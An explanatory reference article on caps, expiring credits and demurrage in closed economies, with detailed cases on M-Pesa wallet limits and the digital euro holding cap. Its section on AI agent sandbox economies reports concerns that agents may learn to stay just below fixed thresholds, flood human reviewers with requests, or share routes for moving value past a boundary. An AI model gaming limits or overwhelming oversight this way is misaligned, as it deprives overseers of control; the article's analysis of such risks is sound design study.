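# Balance caps, expiring credits and demurrage: limiting how much value builds up in a closed economy

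## How value builds up in a closed economy, and three ways to limit it

A closed economy is a system of exchange designed to keep its money or credit inside, or to let it out only through set channels. Gift cards, online game gold, scrip that a town prints for its own shops, and mobile-money wallets such as Kenya's M-Pesa all work this way. If a wallet in such an economy receives 10 units a month and its owner spends nothing, it holds 120 units after one year and 1,200 after ten. At some point, the owner starts to consider using the money outside the system.

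Designers worry about that moment because of leakage, which is value leaving a bounded economy by routes they did not intend or on a scale they did not want. Selling game gold to a stranger for dollars leaks value, as does selling a gift card at a discount for cash. One common response is to limit how much value can build up, on the reasoning that less value inside means less to leak. But most such limits also make the money worse to hold, so people are more likely to get rid of it.

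Limits on money restrict either a stock or a flow. A stock limit restricts how much value an account may hold at once. A flow limit restricts how much may move in a given period, such as the amount spent per day or withdrawn per month. It is easy to choose the wrong one. If a wallet receives 100 a month and a flow limit lets its owner spend only 60, the balance grows by at least 40 a month, so the spending limit causes the buildup that a stock limit would prevent. A flow limit on withdrawals slows them but doesn't stop them. With a limit of 50 a month, a wallet holding 1,000 takes at least 20 months to empty, and the owner of a wallet that receives 10 a month can withdraw all of that income without reaching the limit.

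### Sandbox economies and their boundaries

The newest candidates for such limits are markets in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a set of linked digital markets of this kind a sandbox economy. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside it can affect each other. A sandbox can arise by design or by accident. Unless something changes, they expect a vast and highly permeable one to arise by accident, which in practice would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They would prefer a deliberately designed boundary, because a sudden crash among fast-trading agents could otherwise spread to other markets. One tool they suggest is a separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money under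 some degree of human oversight.

They do not want to seal the boundary, because agents have to deal with people and businesses who use ordinary money, and "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". A follow-up later the same year, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this difficulty "the leakage problem". An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let dangerous capabilities out. This leakage is broader than the leakage of money. The two are connected, though, because in the earlier paper's scenario owners could convert agent currency into a budget for computing power or for actions in the real world.

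Seen from there, a limit on balances looks attractive. It promises to lower the stakes at the boundary while leaving the boundary open.

### What goes in and what comes out

Closed credits often exist so that holders can save them for later use. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) describes a scheme for allocating flight slots when bad weather or another shock cuts an airport's capacity. Airlines that end up with fewer slots than their scaled entitlement receive credits, airlines that end up with more pay credits, and unused credits carry forward to the next block of time. Airlines would have much less reason to give up a slot if they couldn't save the credits for later.

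AI agents need a balance to keep running. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) models an agent's "energy" each day as the previous day's energy, minus a cost for every model call and a fixed daily cost, plus pay for accepted tasks and transfers from other agents, minus transfers to them. An agent whose energy reaches zero drops out. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a cryptocurrency tied to the price of computation, models an agent's next treasury as its current treasury plus revenue minus operating cost. There too, an agent that runs out of money stops, because it cannot reason or act without paying for tokens. A limit set too low could therefore shut an agent down between jobs.

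Add up such accounts over a whole economy and the transfers cancel, because one account's payment is another account's receipt. What remains is the stock identity:

**change in total value = income − sinks − decay − exits**

Income here means new value, either credits that the operator issues or ordinary money that users bring in and convert. A sink is a purchase, fee or tax that destroys money inside the economy, such as a repair bill in a game whose payment goes to no other player. Decay is value lost when balances shrink or expire under the rules. Exits are everything that leaves, through a gateway or a leak. Ordinary spending does not appear because it only moves money from one wallet to another. Some costs can be either a sink or an exit, depending on where the economy's boundary lies. An agent's payment for model calls is a sink if the operator takes the credits and cancels them, but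 an exit if an outside supplier collects ordinary money.

In a hypothetical economy, a thousand accounts each receive 10 units a month, so income is 10,000. Fees destroy 6,000, so the total balance grows by 4,000 a month indefinitely. If the operator introduces a charge of 1% a month on all balances, the total levels off at 400,000, where the charge removes 4,000 a month. If another 1,000 a month leaks out, the total levels off at 300,000 instead. An operator watching only the total would mistake the leak for an improvement, because a lower total can mean either that a limit is working or that value is escaping it.

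### Three ceilings

Three kinds of rule put a ceiling on the wallet that earns y a month and spends nothing.

A balance cap limits the amount a single account can hold at any time to K, however much the account earns.

Demurrage is a regular charge for holding money, so an idle balance shrinks. If the charge takes a fraction δ of the balance each month, the balance stops growing when the charge equals the monthly income y, which happens at a balance of y/δ. With an income of 10 and a charge of 1%, the ceiling is 1,000. The balance approaches it slowly, reaching about 114 after one year, 500 after almost six years and 700 after ten. Demurrage at this rate has little effect on newcomers and only starts to matter to someone who has been hoarding for years.

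Expiry makes unspent credit worthless after a set date. If each month's income y expires after L months, the wallet never holds more than the last L months' income, yL. With a monthly income of 10 and expiry after 12 months, that limit is 120, which the wallet reaches within a year. Expired credit may become breakage, the trade's term for prepaid value that nobody redeems and the issuer keeps.

Zhang, Basescu and Ford (2020), in *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency*, calculate how demurrage limits the supply of an entire currency. Their design gives every participant the same number of new coins at each minting and takes a fixed fraction α from all existing balances. If the number of participants stays constant, total supply approaches the number of coins issued per minting divided by α but never exceeds it. They suggest issuing each participant 2,922 coins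 a year, one for each hour of an eight-hour day, and charging 2%, which limits the average balance to 146,100 coins. One participant can still hold far more than that by earning coins from others. A wallet's own ceiling, y/δ, counts everything it receives, including wages and gifts, so wallets that receive more have higher ceilings.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a 2% charge gives their coin a "tenure" of 50 years. More generally, decay at a rate of 1/L per period produces the same ceiling as expiry after L periods, so expiry after 12 months matches a charge of about 8.3% a month. But someone who always spends their oldest credit first, and does so within the year, loses nothing to expiry, while demurrage charges everyone who holds money on the day it is collected.

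These rules also differ in how easily owners can get round them. Splitting value over several accounts, each under the limit, defeats a cap, since ten wallets can hold ten times K. It does nothing against demurrage, because 1% of ten small balances is the same as 1% of one large one. A cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator knows who owns which wallet. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the general problem of one person creating many fake identities to claim more than a fair share, and suggest credentials that prove an account belongs to a unique human. For agents, the December 2025 follow-up proposes tying each agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner before letting it into the market. It also warns that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold.

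Caps can also vary between account holders. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sets limits on an agent's economic permissions according to audits of how robustly the agent understands its constraints, and it claims to prove several properties of this scheme, including "bounded exposure". This shifts the focus from how much an account holds to how far its holder can be trusted, and it requires someone to run the audits.

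All three ceilings assume that income does not depend on the balance, which may not hold for AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "capability-wealth feedback loop", in which capable agents earn more money, spend it on computing power, become more capable and earn more again. Experiments have found that more capable agents get better deals in negotiations with other agents, but the step from better deals to runaway wealth is an extrapolation by Tomašev and colleagues. If the loop exists and each unit an agent holds brings in 3% a month, a 1% monthly charge slows growth to 2% but sets no ceiling. A cap still limits the balance to K, but the agent can turn each month's income into hardware or data before reaching it.

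Hardware in that example is a substitute store of value, something people (or agents) hold in place of the limited money. Cash, a rare game item or a debt owed by a friend can also serve. When a wallet's owner exchanges money for a substitute, the value disappears from the wallet's accounts, but the owner is no poorer. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own coin may make other currencies and non-monetary wealth more attractive as investments, since the charge falls only on money. They expect the coin to appeal mainly to people with social or political motives.

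### When leaving pays

The model below, made for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates how strongly a limit pushes value out of the economy. It assumes an owner who cares only about money and sees nothing worth buying inside.

Each unit is worth g more outside the economy than inside, perhaps because it earns interest there or buys things that nobody sells inside. Moving it out costs a proportion c, which could be a redemption fee (the operator's charge for exchanging inside money for ordinary money) or the discount that a black-market buyer demands. Each move also has a fixed cost F, which covers the time it takes, any approval procedure and the risk that the operator closes the account. The net gain from moving out a balance x is (g − c)x − F, which is positive once x exceeds F/(g − c), the exit threshold. With F = 20, g = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 20/0.05 = 400. The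 wallet that earns 10 a month reaches it after 40 months.

If the economy also charges demurrage of 1% a month, and the owner had planned to leave the money alone for 12 months, about 0.886 of each unit left inside would remain at the end of the year. Moving it out avoids that loss, which adds about 0.114 to the gain from leaving. The net gain per unit rises from 0.05 to about 0.164, and the threshold falls from 400 to about 122, which the wallet passes in its 13th month. The charge that would hold the balance under 1,000 in the very long run therefore brings the first profitable exit forward by more than two years.

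In the example, a higher charge does not keep the balance below the threshold permanently at any rate a currency could survive, because the threshold falls along with the ceiling. At 5% a month the ceiling is 200 and the threshold is about 39. At 10% they are 100 and about 26. The ceiling drops below the threshold only at around 53% a month, when there is hardly any money left.

The result depends heavily on the 12-month plan and on the assumption that there is nothing to buy inside. An owner who means to spend the money next month saves only 0.01 per unit by leaving now, and the threshold falls only to about 333. Silvio Gesell, the economic reformer whose ideas inspired the decaying notes of the Austrian town of Wörgl in the 1930s, wanted a charge on idle money to encourage holders to spend. If there are shops inside, demurrage makes both spending there and leaving more attractive than holding,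 and people's choice between them depends on what the shops stock and how far away the exit is.

Expiry is harsher on the same patient owner. Under a 12-month limit, any unit left in the wallet that long is lost, so the owner gains 1 + g − c, or 1.05, for each unit moved out. The wallet reaches the threshold of about 19 in its second month.

A cap, by contrast, does not affect units below it. If the cap is under 400, the resting balance never gets large enough to be worth moving. The incentive to move value out applies to income that arrives when the wallet is already full. If the rules cancel the excess, each excess unit is worth nothing inside and gains 1.05 by leaving. An owner with an excess of 10 a month would gain 10.5 by moving it, which does not cover the fixed cost of 20, so the excess stays and lapses. An owner with an excess of 50 would gain 52.5 and moves it. The cap therefore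 keeps small earners in but encourages large earners, who have the most value to leak, to move their excess out.

Even a small earner can do better by planning more than a month ahead. If the cap is 120 and the wallet is full, moving out only this month's 10 isn't worth the effort. But moving out all 120 makes room for the next year's income, which the cap would otherwise destroy, so the trip is worth 126 against a cost of 20. An owner who plans a year ahead empties the wallet every twelve months, and over time nearly everything the account earns ends up outside.

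Losing value at the cap is a design choice, and at least one design avoids it. *Digital euro holding limits*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, explains the "reverse waterfall" planned for the digital euro, the electronic cash that the European Central Bank intends to issue. Money received above the holding limit moves automatically into a linked bank account. The owner loses nothing and pays no fixed cost, so has no reason to look for an unofficial way around the limit. This works because the designers accept the excess being held in a bank. In a sandbox for AI agents, the linked account might be outside the boundary, and the waterfall would then move value out automatically.

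### Paying the fixed cost once or every time

So far F has been the price of a single exit. It matters a great deal whether the owner has to pay F again for the next one.

Some fixed costs recur, such as a flat withdrawal fee or a human approval for each transfer. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar check in *Distributional AGI Safety*, where a person would verify financial transactions and other outputs before they affect real-world systems. With a recurring cost, an owner with an excess of 10 a month either leaves it in the economy or saves up for a rare, large transfer, so the operator has only a few big withdrawals to examine. However, Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human checks would remain practicable if a capable system flooded the reviewers with requests. A recurring cost also falls on every legitimate exchange, and those exchanges are what make a permeable sandbox worth having.

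The owner pays other fixed costs only once, such as the cost of opening an outside account, finding a trustworthy buyer or writing software to convert one kind of credit into another. After that, the threshold for every later exit is zero, provided g is larger than c. The owner with an excess of 10 a month, who would never pay 20 each time, recovers a single payment of 20 in two months. If the operator later abolished the cap, value would still leave in this model, because the route would already be open and the owner would still gain 0.05 on each unit moved out.

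Agents may be especially prone to this. The patient owner of one wallet has to find a way out alone, but agents can borrow skills from one another through direct communication, as Tomašev and colleagues note in discussing how groups of agents might become more capable. If one agent works out a conversion route and shares it, the others can use it at little or no cost. A fixed cost that would deter each agent separately could then be incurred only once for the whole population.

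A limit can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another, because the balance inside the economy may shrink when owners move value out. Two questions apply to each of the following cases, from phone wallets to emission permits: did the limit shrink the balance, and did it raise the gain from moving the next unit out?

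## Mobile-money balance ceilings: M-Pesa and tiered wallets

The telephone company Safaricom has capped balances on M-Pesa, its Kenyan mobile-money service, since it launched in March 2007. The cap is now ten times as high as it was at launch.

A customer adds money by handing cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who sends the same amount of electronic money to the customer's phone. To withdraw, the customer sends electronic money to an agent and takes cash. The customer can also use the electronic money to pay other people, shops and utilities without a bank account.

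A trust holds real money to match the electronic money. Ndung'u (2017), a former governor of the Central Bank of Kenya, describes in *M-Pesa* how the central bank's lawyers set up the trust before Kenya had a payments law. Trustees controlled the money, which was held in an account at the Commercial Bank of Africa. Safaricom could not spend it, and its creditors could not have claimed it in a bankruptcy.

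The trust's money earns interest, but Kenyan rules require that interest to go to charity rather than to customers, according to Radio Generation's *Former CBK governor proposes new benefit for mobile money customers*. Patrick Njoroge, a former governor of the Central Bank of Kenya, proposed in 2026 that customers get part of it as a bonus. Without such a bonus, an M-Pesa wallet is a poor place for savings even below the cap, because a bank account or a fund pays interest.

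### Why the central bank set limits

Ndung'u attributes the original limits to settlement risk, the danger that a payment fails or stalls because the money and the thing it pays for do not change hands together. The central bank raised the limits in stages as confidence grew and the platform spread to other banks.

By 2018 the central bank's main worry was crime. Nation's *Safaricom wants Sh140,000 daily M-Pesa limit increased* reported that the bank was reluctant to raise the limit because criminals might launder money or finance terrorism through mobile wallets.

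Banks had their own reasons to like a low ceiling. Business Daily's *Joseph’s M-Pesa dream that triggered Kenya’s mobile money revolution* recounts that they argued a wallet able to store money would cost them deposits, and that the finance minister ordered an audit of M-Pesa, which the service passed in January 2009. Ndung’u says the leading banks also resisted when the central bank let M-Pesa connect to savings accounts, because they feared small savers would leave in large numbers. The central bank, however, has always given risk as its reason for the limits. By contrast, central banks have proposed caps on their own digital money that are openly meant to protect bank deposits.

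### The limits from 2007 to 2026

All amounts are in Kenyan shillings (KSh). Business Daily's account of the launch mentions no daily limit.

| From | One payment | One day | Balance | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | 35,000 | – | 50,000 | Settlement risk |
| By March 2017 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 100,000 | Growing confidence in the system |
| March 2020 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | Less handling of cash in the pandemic |
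| 15 August 2023 | 150,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Convenience, above all for small firms |
| 21 September 2023 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Larger digital payments |

The early increases are hard to date. TechMoran, reposting a newspaper report from March 2017, says the limit on one payment was 35,000 shillings in 2010, then 50,000, then 70,000. Vendors had complained that the limit was too low, especially for selling air tickets. The Treasury also wanted a higher limit because it had just launched M-Akiba, a government bond sold only by phone, and the daily limit stopped anyone from buying more than 140,000 shillings' worth in a day.

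In 2018 Safaricom asked the central bank to double the daily limit. Its chief customer officer, Sylvia Mulinge, called the request "a cry of Kenyans", but Citizen Digital's *Safaricom now seeks to increase M-Pesa daily limit* reported that she also said the company did not feel held back by the existing limit. The head of the rival operator Telkom Kenya thought the limit adequate.

The central bank agreed to raise the limits in March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Kenya. It wanted people to handle fewer banknotes and, over the medium term, to use less cash, according to theG&BJournal's *Central Bank of Kenya announces emergency measures* (2020). It also abolished the limit on a customer's monthly total. The emergency measures were due to end on 30 June 2020 (Itimu, *Central Bank of Kenya Allows Safaricom to Double MPESA Transaction Limits*, 2020), but the higher limits stayed. Later accounts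 give the previous balance cap as 140,000 or 150,000 shillings, but reports from 2017 and 2018 give it as 100,000, so the cap tripled to 300,000.

Before the next rise, the daily limit was 300,000 shillings, as Safaricom (2023) said when it announced the change and as reports from March 2020 agree. Business Daily's *Safaricom triples daily M-Pesa limits to Sh500,000* put it at 150,000, which was the limit on a single payment. The two are easy to confuse. Even the Central Bank of Kenya's September 2023 release, *Increase in Mobile Money Transaction and Wallet Limits*, describes the move from 150,000 to 250,000 as a change to the transaction limit in one paragraph and to the "daily" limit in another.

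For five weeks in 2023, a customer needed four payments to empty a full wallet of 500,000 shillings. On 21 September, Safaricom raised the limit on a single payment to 250,000, so two were enough. The central bank said in its release that some businesses "have been constrained by the size of the mobile money wallet". It also required providers to strengthen their controls against money laundering and fraud.

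The main limits have not changed since. Safaricom's *M-PESA Charges* gives a maximum balance of 500,000 and a limit of 250,000 on one payment, and HapaKenya's *Safaricom M-PESA charges 2026* (2026) has the same numbers. Tech-ish's *2020 COVID reshapes mobile money · M-PESA Africa born · Business tools debut* (2026) instead reports 250,000 as the wallet limit from 2024.

Limits on transfers between wallets and banks did change. In late 2024 Absa Bank cut the maximum transfer from its accounts to mobile wallets from KSh 500,000 to KSh 150,000, citing customers' security, according to Khusoko's *Absa Bank slashes mobile money transfer limits* (2024). In 2025 M-Pesa customers became able to send up to KSh 500,000 to a bank in a single payment through PesaLink, the banks' own transfer network, as TechCabal's *M-PESA users can now send up to $3,850 to banks with PesaLink* reports.

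### How much can pass through a full wallet

A trader who receives 500,000 shillings every morning and pays it all out by evening never breaks the balance cap, yet moves 182.5 million shillings through the wallet in a year, 365 times what it can hold. (If Safaricom counts receipts as well as payments towards the daily limit, the figure is half that.) At the 2018 limits, the same calculation gives 51.1 million a year, or less if the monthly limit stopped the trader earlier. When the central bank abolished the monthly limit, it removed the only restriction on how much a user could move over any period longer than a day.

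A balance cap does little against someone who wants to move money without storing it. Business Daily describes such a case from the trial over the 2019 attack on the DusitD2 hotel in Nairobi. Prosecutors alleged that one suspect registered several M-Pesa accounts, received large sums from South Africa and withdrew them through a till at a local bank, and that the money then went to Somalia. If that is right, the balance cap barely mattered, and each extra account added another daily transaction allowance. Safaricom told the court that it had already flagged the suspect's withdrawals, so if any control worked, it was monitoring.

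### Who reaches the ceiling

Most M-Pesa customers have never been near the balance cap. PYMNTS's *Mobile Payments go Viral* describes a survey of early users in which 21% said they stored money in M-Pesa, but fewer than 1% of accounts held more than 1,000 shillings, a fiftieth of the cap at launch. Payments are also small. Tech-ish reports 37.15 billion transactions worth 38.29 trillion shillings in the year to March 2025, an average of about 1,030 shillings each.

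The higher limits therefore matter to a small group. Just after the rise in 2020, people made about 5,457 payments a day of between 70,001 and 150,000 shillings, which the old limit had ruled out. These payments totalled 564 million shillings a day, according to Business Today's *Kenyans Capitalise on Higher Mobile Money Limit to Move Sh564mn Per Day*. M-Pesa handled around 17 million transactions a day in late 2018, so the new band made up roughly one payment in 3,000. Njoroge, then governor, took the numbers as proof that the higher limit was needed. They may be, but they don't show how many of the payments were new business and how many were ones that customers had previously split in two or sent through a bank.

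In 2023 the central bank made a larger claim, giving the higher limits part of the credit for growth in payments to tills, the numbers that shops use to collect money. Between March 2020 and June 2023, these payments rose by 433% in volume but only 166% in value, so the average till payment halved. A higher ceiling on large payments cannot explain a surge in small ones. Better explanations are the central bank's 2020 waiver of fees on payments up to 1,000 shillings and people's fear of handling banknotes. The bank's argument fits the figures for paybills better, which people use mostly for bills and larger accounts. Their value grew faster than their volume, so the average payment rose by about an eighth.

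Small firms had the strongest complaint about the cap. According to Safaricom's announcement, more than 606,000 businesses received 1.625 trillion shillings in the year to March 2023, or about 7,350 shillings a day each. At that rate, an average business would have needed around six weeks of takings, with nothing spent, to reach the old cap of 300,000. But wholesalers or sellers of air tickets might reach it in days, and a customer's payment could then fail because the wallet was too full to accept it. The sender keeps the money and has to find another way to pay, whereas the hypothetical cap in the previous section destroys the excess.

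### Where the savings go

People move large sums out of M-Pesa wallets, mostly through channels the designers built. Sakwa K (2023), in *M-Pesa Transaction Limit Increased to a Quarter Million*, puts deposits into bank accounts through M-Pesa at 587 billion shillings a month. Some of that is surely businesses banking their takings, and nobody has shown how much of it the cap causes.

Interest alone would give customers reason enough to move money out of their M-Pesa wallets. Withdrawing 250,000 shillings from an agent costs 309 shillings, or 0.12%. At 10% a year, the rate that the M-Akiba bond paid in 2017, that sum earns the fee back in under five days. Since January 2025 customers have not needed an agent, because they can open Ziidi, a money market fund, inside M-Pesa. It pays interest daily and charges nothing for deposits or withdrawals. By March 2025 it had more than 450,000 customers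 and 7.5 billion shillings, an average of at most about 16,700 shillings each, and by March 2026 it had 4.3 million customers, Tech-ish reports. That average is far below the cap of 500,000 shillings, so avoiding the cap was not why these customers invested.

None of this is leakage in the sense used here, because the central bank wanted it to happen. Ndung'u recalls a meeting at which Bill Gates told the governor that M-Pesa's growth was impressive but wasn't feeding into bank lending, and that it could change people's lives if they could save in the banking system. The central bank later issued rules that linked wallets to savings accounts. It waived the charges for moving money between wallets and banks in 2020 and brought them back at a much lower level in January 2023, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Reintroduction of Charges for Mobile Money Wallet and Bank Account Transactions*.

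### Several SIM cards, and limits that rise with identity

Kenyans can openly split money between wallets. Airtel Money, M-Pesa's main rival, raised its own cap to 500,000 shillings in August 2023, so someone with both services can hold a million. HapaKenya's table shows that sending any sum between 20,001 and 250,000 shillings to either network costs 108 shillings. Moving 500,000 shillings from one wallet to the other therefore takes two payments and costs 216 shillings, or 0.04% of the amount.

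It is unclear how many people do this to avoid the limit. Radio Generation cites central bank data showing 94.35 million registered mobile-money accounts in July 2026, in a country of fewer than 60 million people, so plenty of Kenyans must have more than one. But the count includes dormant accounts and people who keep a second SIM card for cheaper calls. Most wallets also hold so little that the cap is an unlikely motive for many people with several accounts.

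Some regulators deal with splitting by tying the limit to proof of identity. In India, the central bank's 2021 rules for prepaid wallets let a customer who gives only a verified phone number and a self-declared identity number hold up to 10,000 rupees. That customer can load up to 10,000 rupees a month and 120,000 a year, and can spend the money only on goods and services. Full identity checks raise the balance limit to 200,000 rupees and allow cash withdrawals and transfers to other people. In the European Union, a 2018 directive lets issuers of electronic money skip identity checks only on products that store no more than €150. Reloadable products qualify only if they also limit payments to €150 a month. Cash withdrawals above €50 require identification.

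Both systems limit how much customers they can't identify can move relative to how much they can hold. A basic Indian wallet can move 12 times its balance cap in a year, compared with 365 times for an M-Pesa wallet. The limits also affect how much someone can hold by splitting money across accounts. Twenty unidentified cards of €150 hold only €3,000 in total, while twenty M-Pesa wallets could hold 10 million shillings.

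M-Pesa has no such tiers. Safaricom's tariff page lists one set of limits for everyone. Customers have to show an identity document to register, so in principle Safaricom could add up one person's wallets, but the published limit is per account, and no single company can see what a customer holds with its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every AI agent to a verified legal owner, which would make it possible to add up an owner's holdings across markets, provided that all the markets in which the agent trades share the information.

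### Did the cap fail, or did the regulator relax?

There is little evidence that regulators raised the M-Pesa balance cap from 50,000 to 500,000 shillings because users kept reaching and evading it. Safaricom said in 2018 that the limits weren't holding it back, and most balances were tiny. The number of wallets at the limit would be the most useful figure, but the central bank's 2023 release gives six growth rates for payments and no figures on balances.

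Ndung'u's account supports the more favourable interpretation, that a cautious regulator loosened its limits as it learned to monitor the system. The 2023 increase also fits, since it came with conditions on risk controls, but the 2020 increase does not. The central bank had been unwilling for two years, then agreed within days, with no sign that its monitoring had improved in between. Refusing had become harder to justify because a limit that sent people back to banknotes was now a health risk. The emergency limit then became the starting point for the next increase.

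A third explanation is that M-Pesa's users changed what they did with it. The launch limits suited people sending money home to relatives, but not wholesalers, air-ticket sellers or buyers of government bonds. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase in the cap. Consumer prices were rising at 6.5% a year in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Safaricom halves M-Pesa merchant fees in CBK-led move* (2026). Had they risen at that rate since the launch, a cap of 50,000 shillings would have needed to reach about 140,000 by August 2023 to keep its value, and the actual cap was more than three times that. The cap has not changed since. At the same rate of inflation, 500,000 shillings would by August 2026 buy only what 414,000 bought when the cap took effect, so the limit tightens a little each year it stays the same.

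## Holding limits for the digital euro and other central bank digital money

The European Central Bank (ECB) wants to be ready to issue a digital euro in 2029, and lawmakers are already arguing about how much one person may hold. The most frequently mentioned limit is €3,000. Kenya's central bank limited M-Pesa balances because it worried about failed payments and, later, crime. The digital euro limit is instead meant to protect the banking system by stopping people from moving too much money out of commercial banks and into digital euro wallets.

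Money in an ordinary bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer, and a failing bank may be unable to pay. A digital euro would be a central bank digital currency. Like a banknote, it would be a debt of the central bank, which can always pay in euros. People would hold it in a wallet run by a bank or payment company, and it would earn no interest.

### How deposits would leave the banks

When a customer moves €3,000 from a bank account into a digital euro wallet, the bank owes the customer €3,000 less, but it also gives up €3,000 of its reserves, the money that banks keep at the central bank. The central bank converts those reserves into digital euros, as a European Parliament committee report (2026) sets out in its version of the draft law. If the bank doesn't have enough spare reserves, it has to borrow from other banks, sell bonds, or offer assets to the central bank as security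 for a loan.

In normal times, losing deposits harms a bank slowly, by raising its costs. If a bank pays 0.25% on current accounts and has to replace the money at 2% (both figures are hypothetical), losing €3,000 in deposits costs it €52.50 a year. A bank that loses many such deposits may charge more for loans or make fewer of them.

In a bank panic, speed matters more to savers than cost. Savers who fear for their bank can already withdraw banknotes, but they have to fetch them and keep them safe, and cash machines run out. With a digital euro, they could move money from a phone in seconds. Under the draft law, the failure of the company that runs the wallet would not affect the holder.

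A cap per person limits the damage in both cases. The euro area has roughly 350 million inhabitants, so with a cap of €3,000, total digital euro holdings would reach their maximum of about €1.05 trillion only if everyone, including infants, held the full amount. The realistic maximum is lower because many people don't have €3,000 in their current accounts.

A €3,000 cap restricts rich savers most. Someone with €200,000 in the bank can move 1.5% of it into digital euros, while someone with €2,000 can move everything. Banks whose customers have small balances are therefore more exposed to deposit outflows than banks that serve the wealthy.

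### The ECB's estimates

Lawmakers asked the ECB what different caps would do to banks. The ECB's *Technical data on the financial stability impact of the digital euro* (2025) reports a simulation of 2,025 banks with limits from €500 to €3,000. The ECB says the numbers are illustrative and not a position on the right limit. Press reports, such as one by Paperjam, nevertheless describe €3,000 as the ECB's proposal.

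The ECB based its estimate for normal times on a survey of people in every euro area country. It assumed that only the 66% of respondents who were likely to try the digital euro would hold any. They said that about 77% of the money would come from bank accounts and most of the rest from cash. At any limit up to €3,000, banks would lose less to the digital euro in normal times than the roughly €127 billion the ECB expects them to gain by 2034 as people stop using cash and leave more money in their accounts.

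The comparison makes the digital euro look better than it should, because people would give up cash with or without it. Leaving out that trend gives a better measure of the digital euro's own effect, which is still small in the ECB's figures. With a €3,000 limit, banks' overall liquidity coverage ratio falls from 166% to 163%. This ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the money it could lose in a month of stress, and regulators normally require at least 100%. The loss of interest income lowers banks' return on equity by 0.09 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the limit. The model assumes banks do not raise their deposit rates to keep customers, though they might well do so.

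To estimate how much money would leave banks in a panic, the ECB assumed that every depositor moves as much as the cap allows, or all their sight deposits (money they can withdraw on demand) if they have less than that. With a €500 cap, €156 billion would leave. With a €3,000 cap, €699 billion would leave. The cap is six times as high but the outflow is only about four and a half times as large, because many depositors have less than €3,000 in sight deposits. The €156 billion figure implies at least 312 million depositors, counting people once for each bank they use, so the average depositor would move at most about €2,240 under the higher cap.

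The €699 billion equals 8.2% of retail sight deposits, so these deposits total around €8.5 trillion. Without a cap, all of them could in principle move into digital euros. An outflow of 8.2% is more than the 5% monthly loss of retail deposits assumed in the liquidity rule, but less than ECB supervisors assumed in their 2019 stress tests.

Only 13 of the 2,025 banks, together holding 0.3% of the sector's assets, would fall to a liquidity ratio of 100% in this scenario. Nine of them would risk falling below that level because they would not have enough suitable assets left to borrow against at the central bank. Banks that rely mainly on retail customers come closest to that level.

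Several assumptions overstate the damage a real panic would do. In the model, banks cannot borrow from one another, the ECB does nothing to help, and no bank lets its ratio drop below 100%, although the rules allow that under stress. Other assumptions understate the damage. The model leaves savings and fixed-term deposits where they are, and it counts only money that moves into digital euros, although frightened depositors would also move money elsewhere. The ECB checked this last point for the larger banks by adding the digital euro outflow to its most extreme stress test, and found that the outflow barely changed how long they could survive.

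Bank runs can happen without digital money. The ECB notes that banks lost 20.9% of retail deposits in Cyprus in 2013 and 25.9% in Greece in 2015. It also notes that deposits can leave without a panic. In Belgium, 6.4% of retail deposits left when the government offered households an attractive savings product, which is not far short of the ECB's worst case for the digital euro. Those savers moved for a better return, but a digital euro that pays no interest has little to offer savers who trust their bank.

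### The banks' estimate

The European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby, commissioned a study from Copenhagen Economics. *Effects of a Digital Euro on Financial Stability and Consumer Welfare* (2023) examines holding limits of €500, €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000, in calm conditions and under stress.

| Estimate | Cap | Money leaving banks | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, panic | €500 | €156 billion | 1.8% of retail sight deposits |
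| ECB, panic | €3,000 | €699 billion | 8.2% of retail sight deposits |
| Copenhagen Economics | €3,000 | Up to €739 billion | 10% of household deposits |

At €3,000 the two estimates of the outflow differ by only about 6%, though they come from opposite sides of the argument. The two sides disagree about its effects. Copenhagen Economics warns of more expensive loans, less credit and worse bank runs. The ECB treats a similar outflow as the result of an event that has never happened in the history of the euro and that nearly all banks would survive. Both expect smaller banks to suffer most.

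Research by ECB staff has mostly supported a cap of about €3,000 per person. An earlier staff paper, reported by PostTrade 360, found that this limit might be enough to protect banks' funding, and Pancaro, Pellicani and colleagues (2024) also concluded that holding limits would reduce the effect on banks' liquidity. Independent estimates are harder to find. Paperjam describes a study that expects little growth in central banks' balance sheets, contrary to the common assumption.

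### Paying with more than the wallet holds

If a digital euro wallet worked like an M-Pesa wallet, which cannot accept a payment that would take it over its limit, a €3,000 cap would prevent people from using it to buy a car that costs more than that. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal solved this by letting users link the wallet to an ordinary bank account. With this link, the cap limits how many digital euros users can hold but not the size of their payments, which removes the reason to evade it.

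Suppose Anna buys Ben's used car for €5,000 when each wallet is capped at €3,000. She has €2,000 in hers and he has €1,000 in his.

1. Anna approves the payment on her phone, and the company that runs her wallet finds that she is €3,000 short.
2. The company draws €3,000 from her linked bank account. Her bank gives up reserves of that amount, and the central bank issues the digital euros.
3. Ben receives €5,000, but his wallet has room for only €2,000.
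4. The other €3,000 goes straight to his bank account. The central bank cancels those digital euros and credits his bank with reserves.

Ben's wallet is now full and Anna's is empty. Together they still hold €3,000 in digital euros, and the total in their bank accounts is also unchanged, so a payment larger than the cap has gone through without reducing bank deposits. Anna could do the same every day, so the cap limits how much she holds but not how much she pays. The ECB calls the movement of money into the bank a "waterfall" and the movement out of it a "reverse waterfall", although some writers, including Bruegel, use "reverse waterfall" for money moving into the bank.

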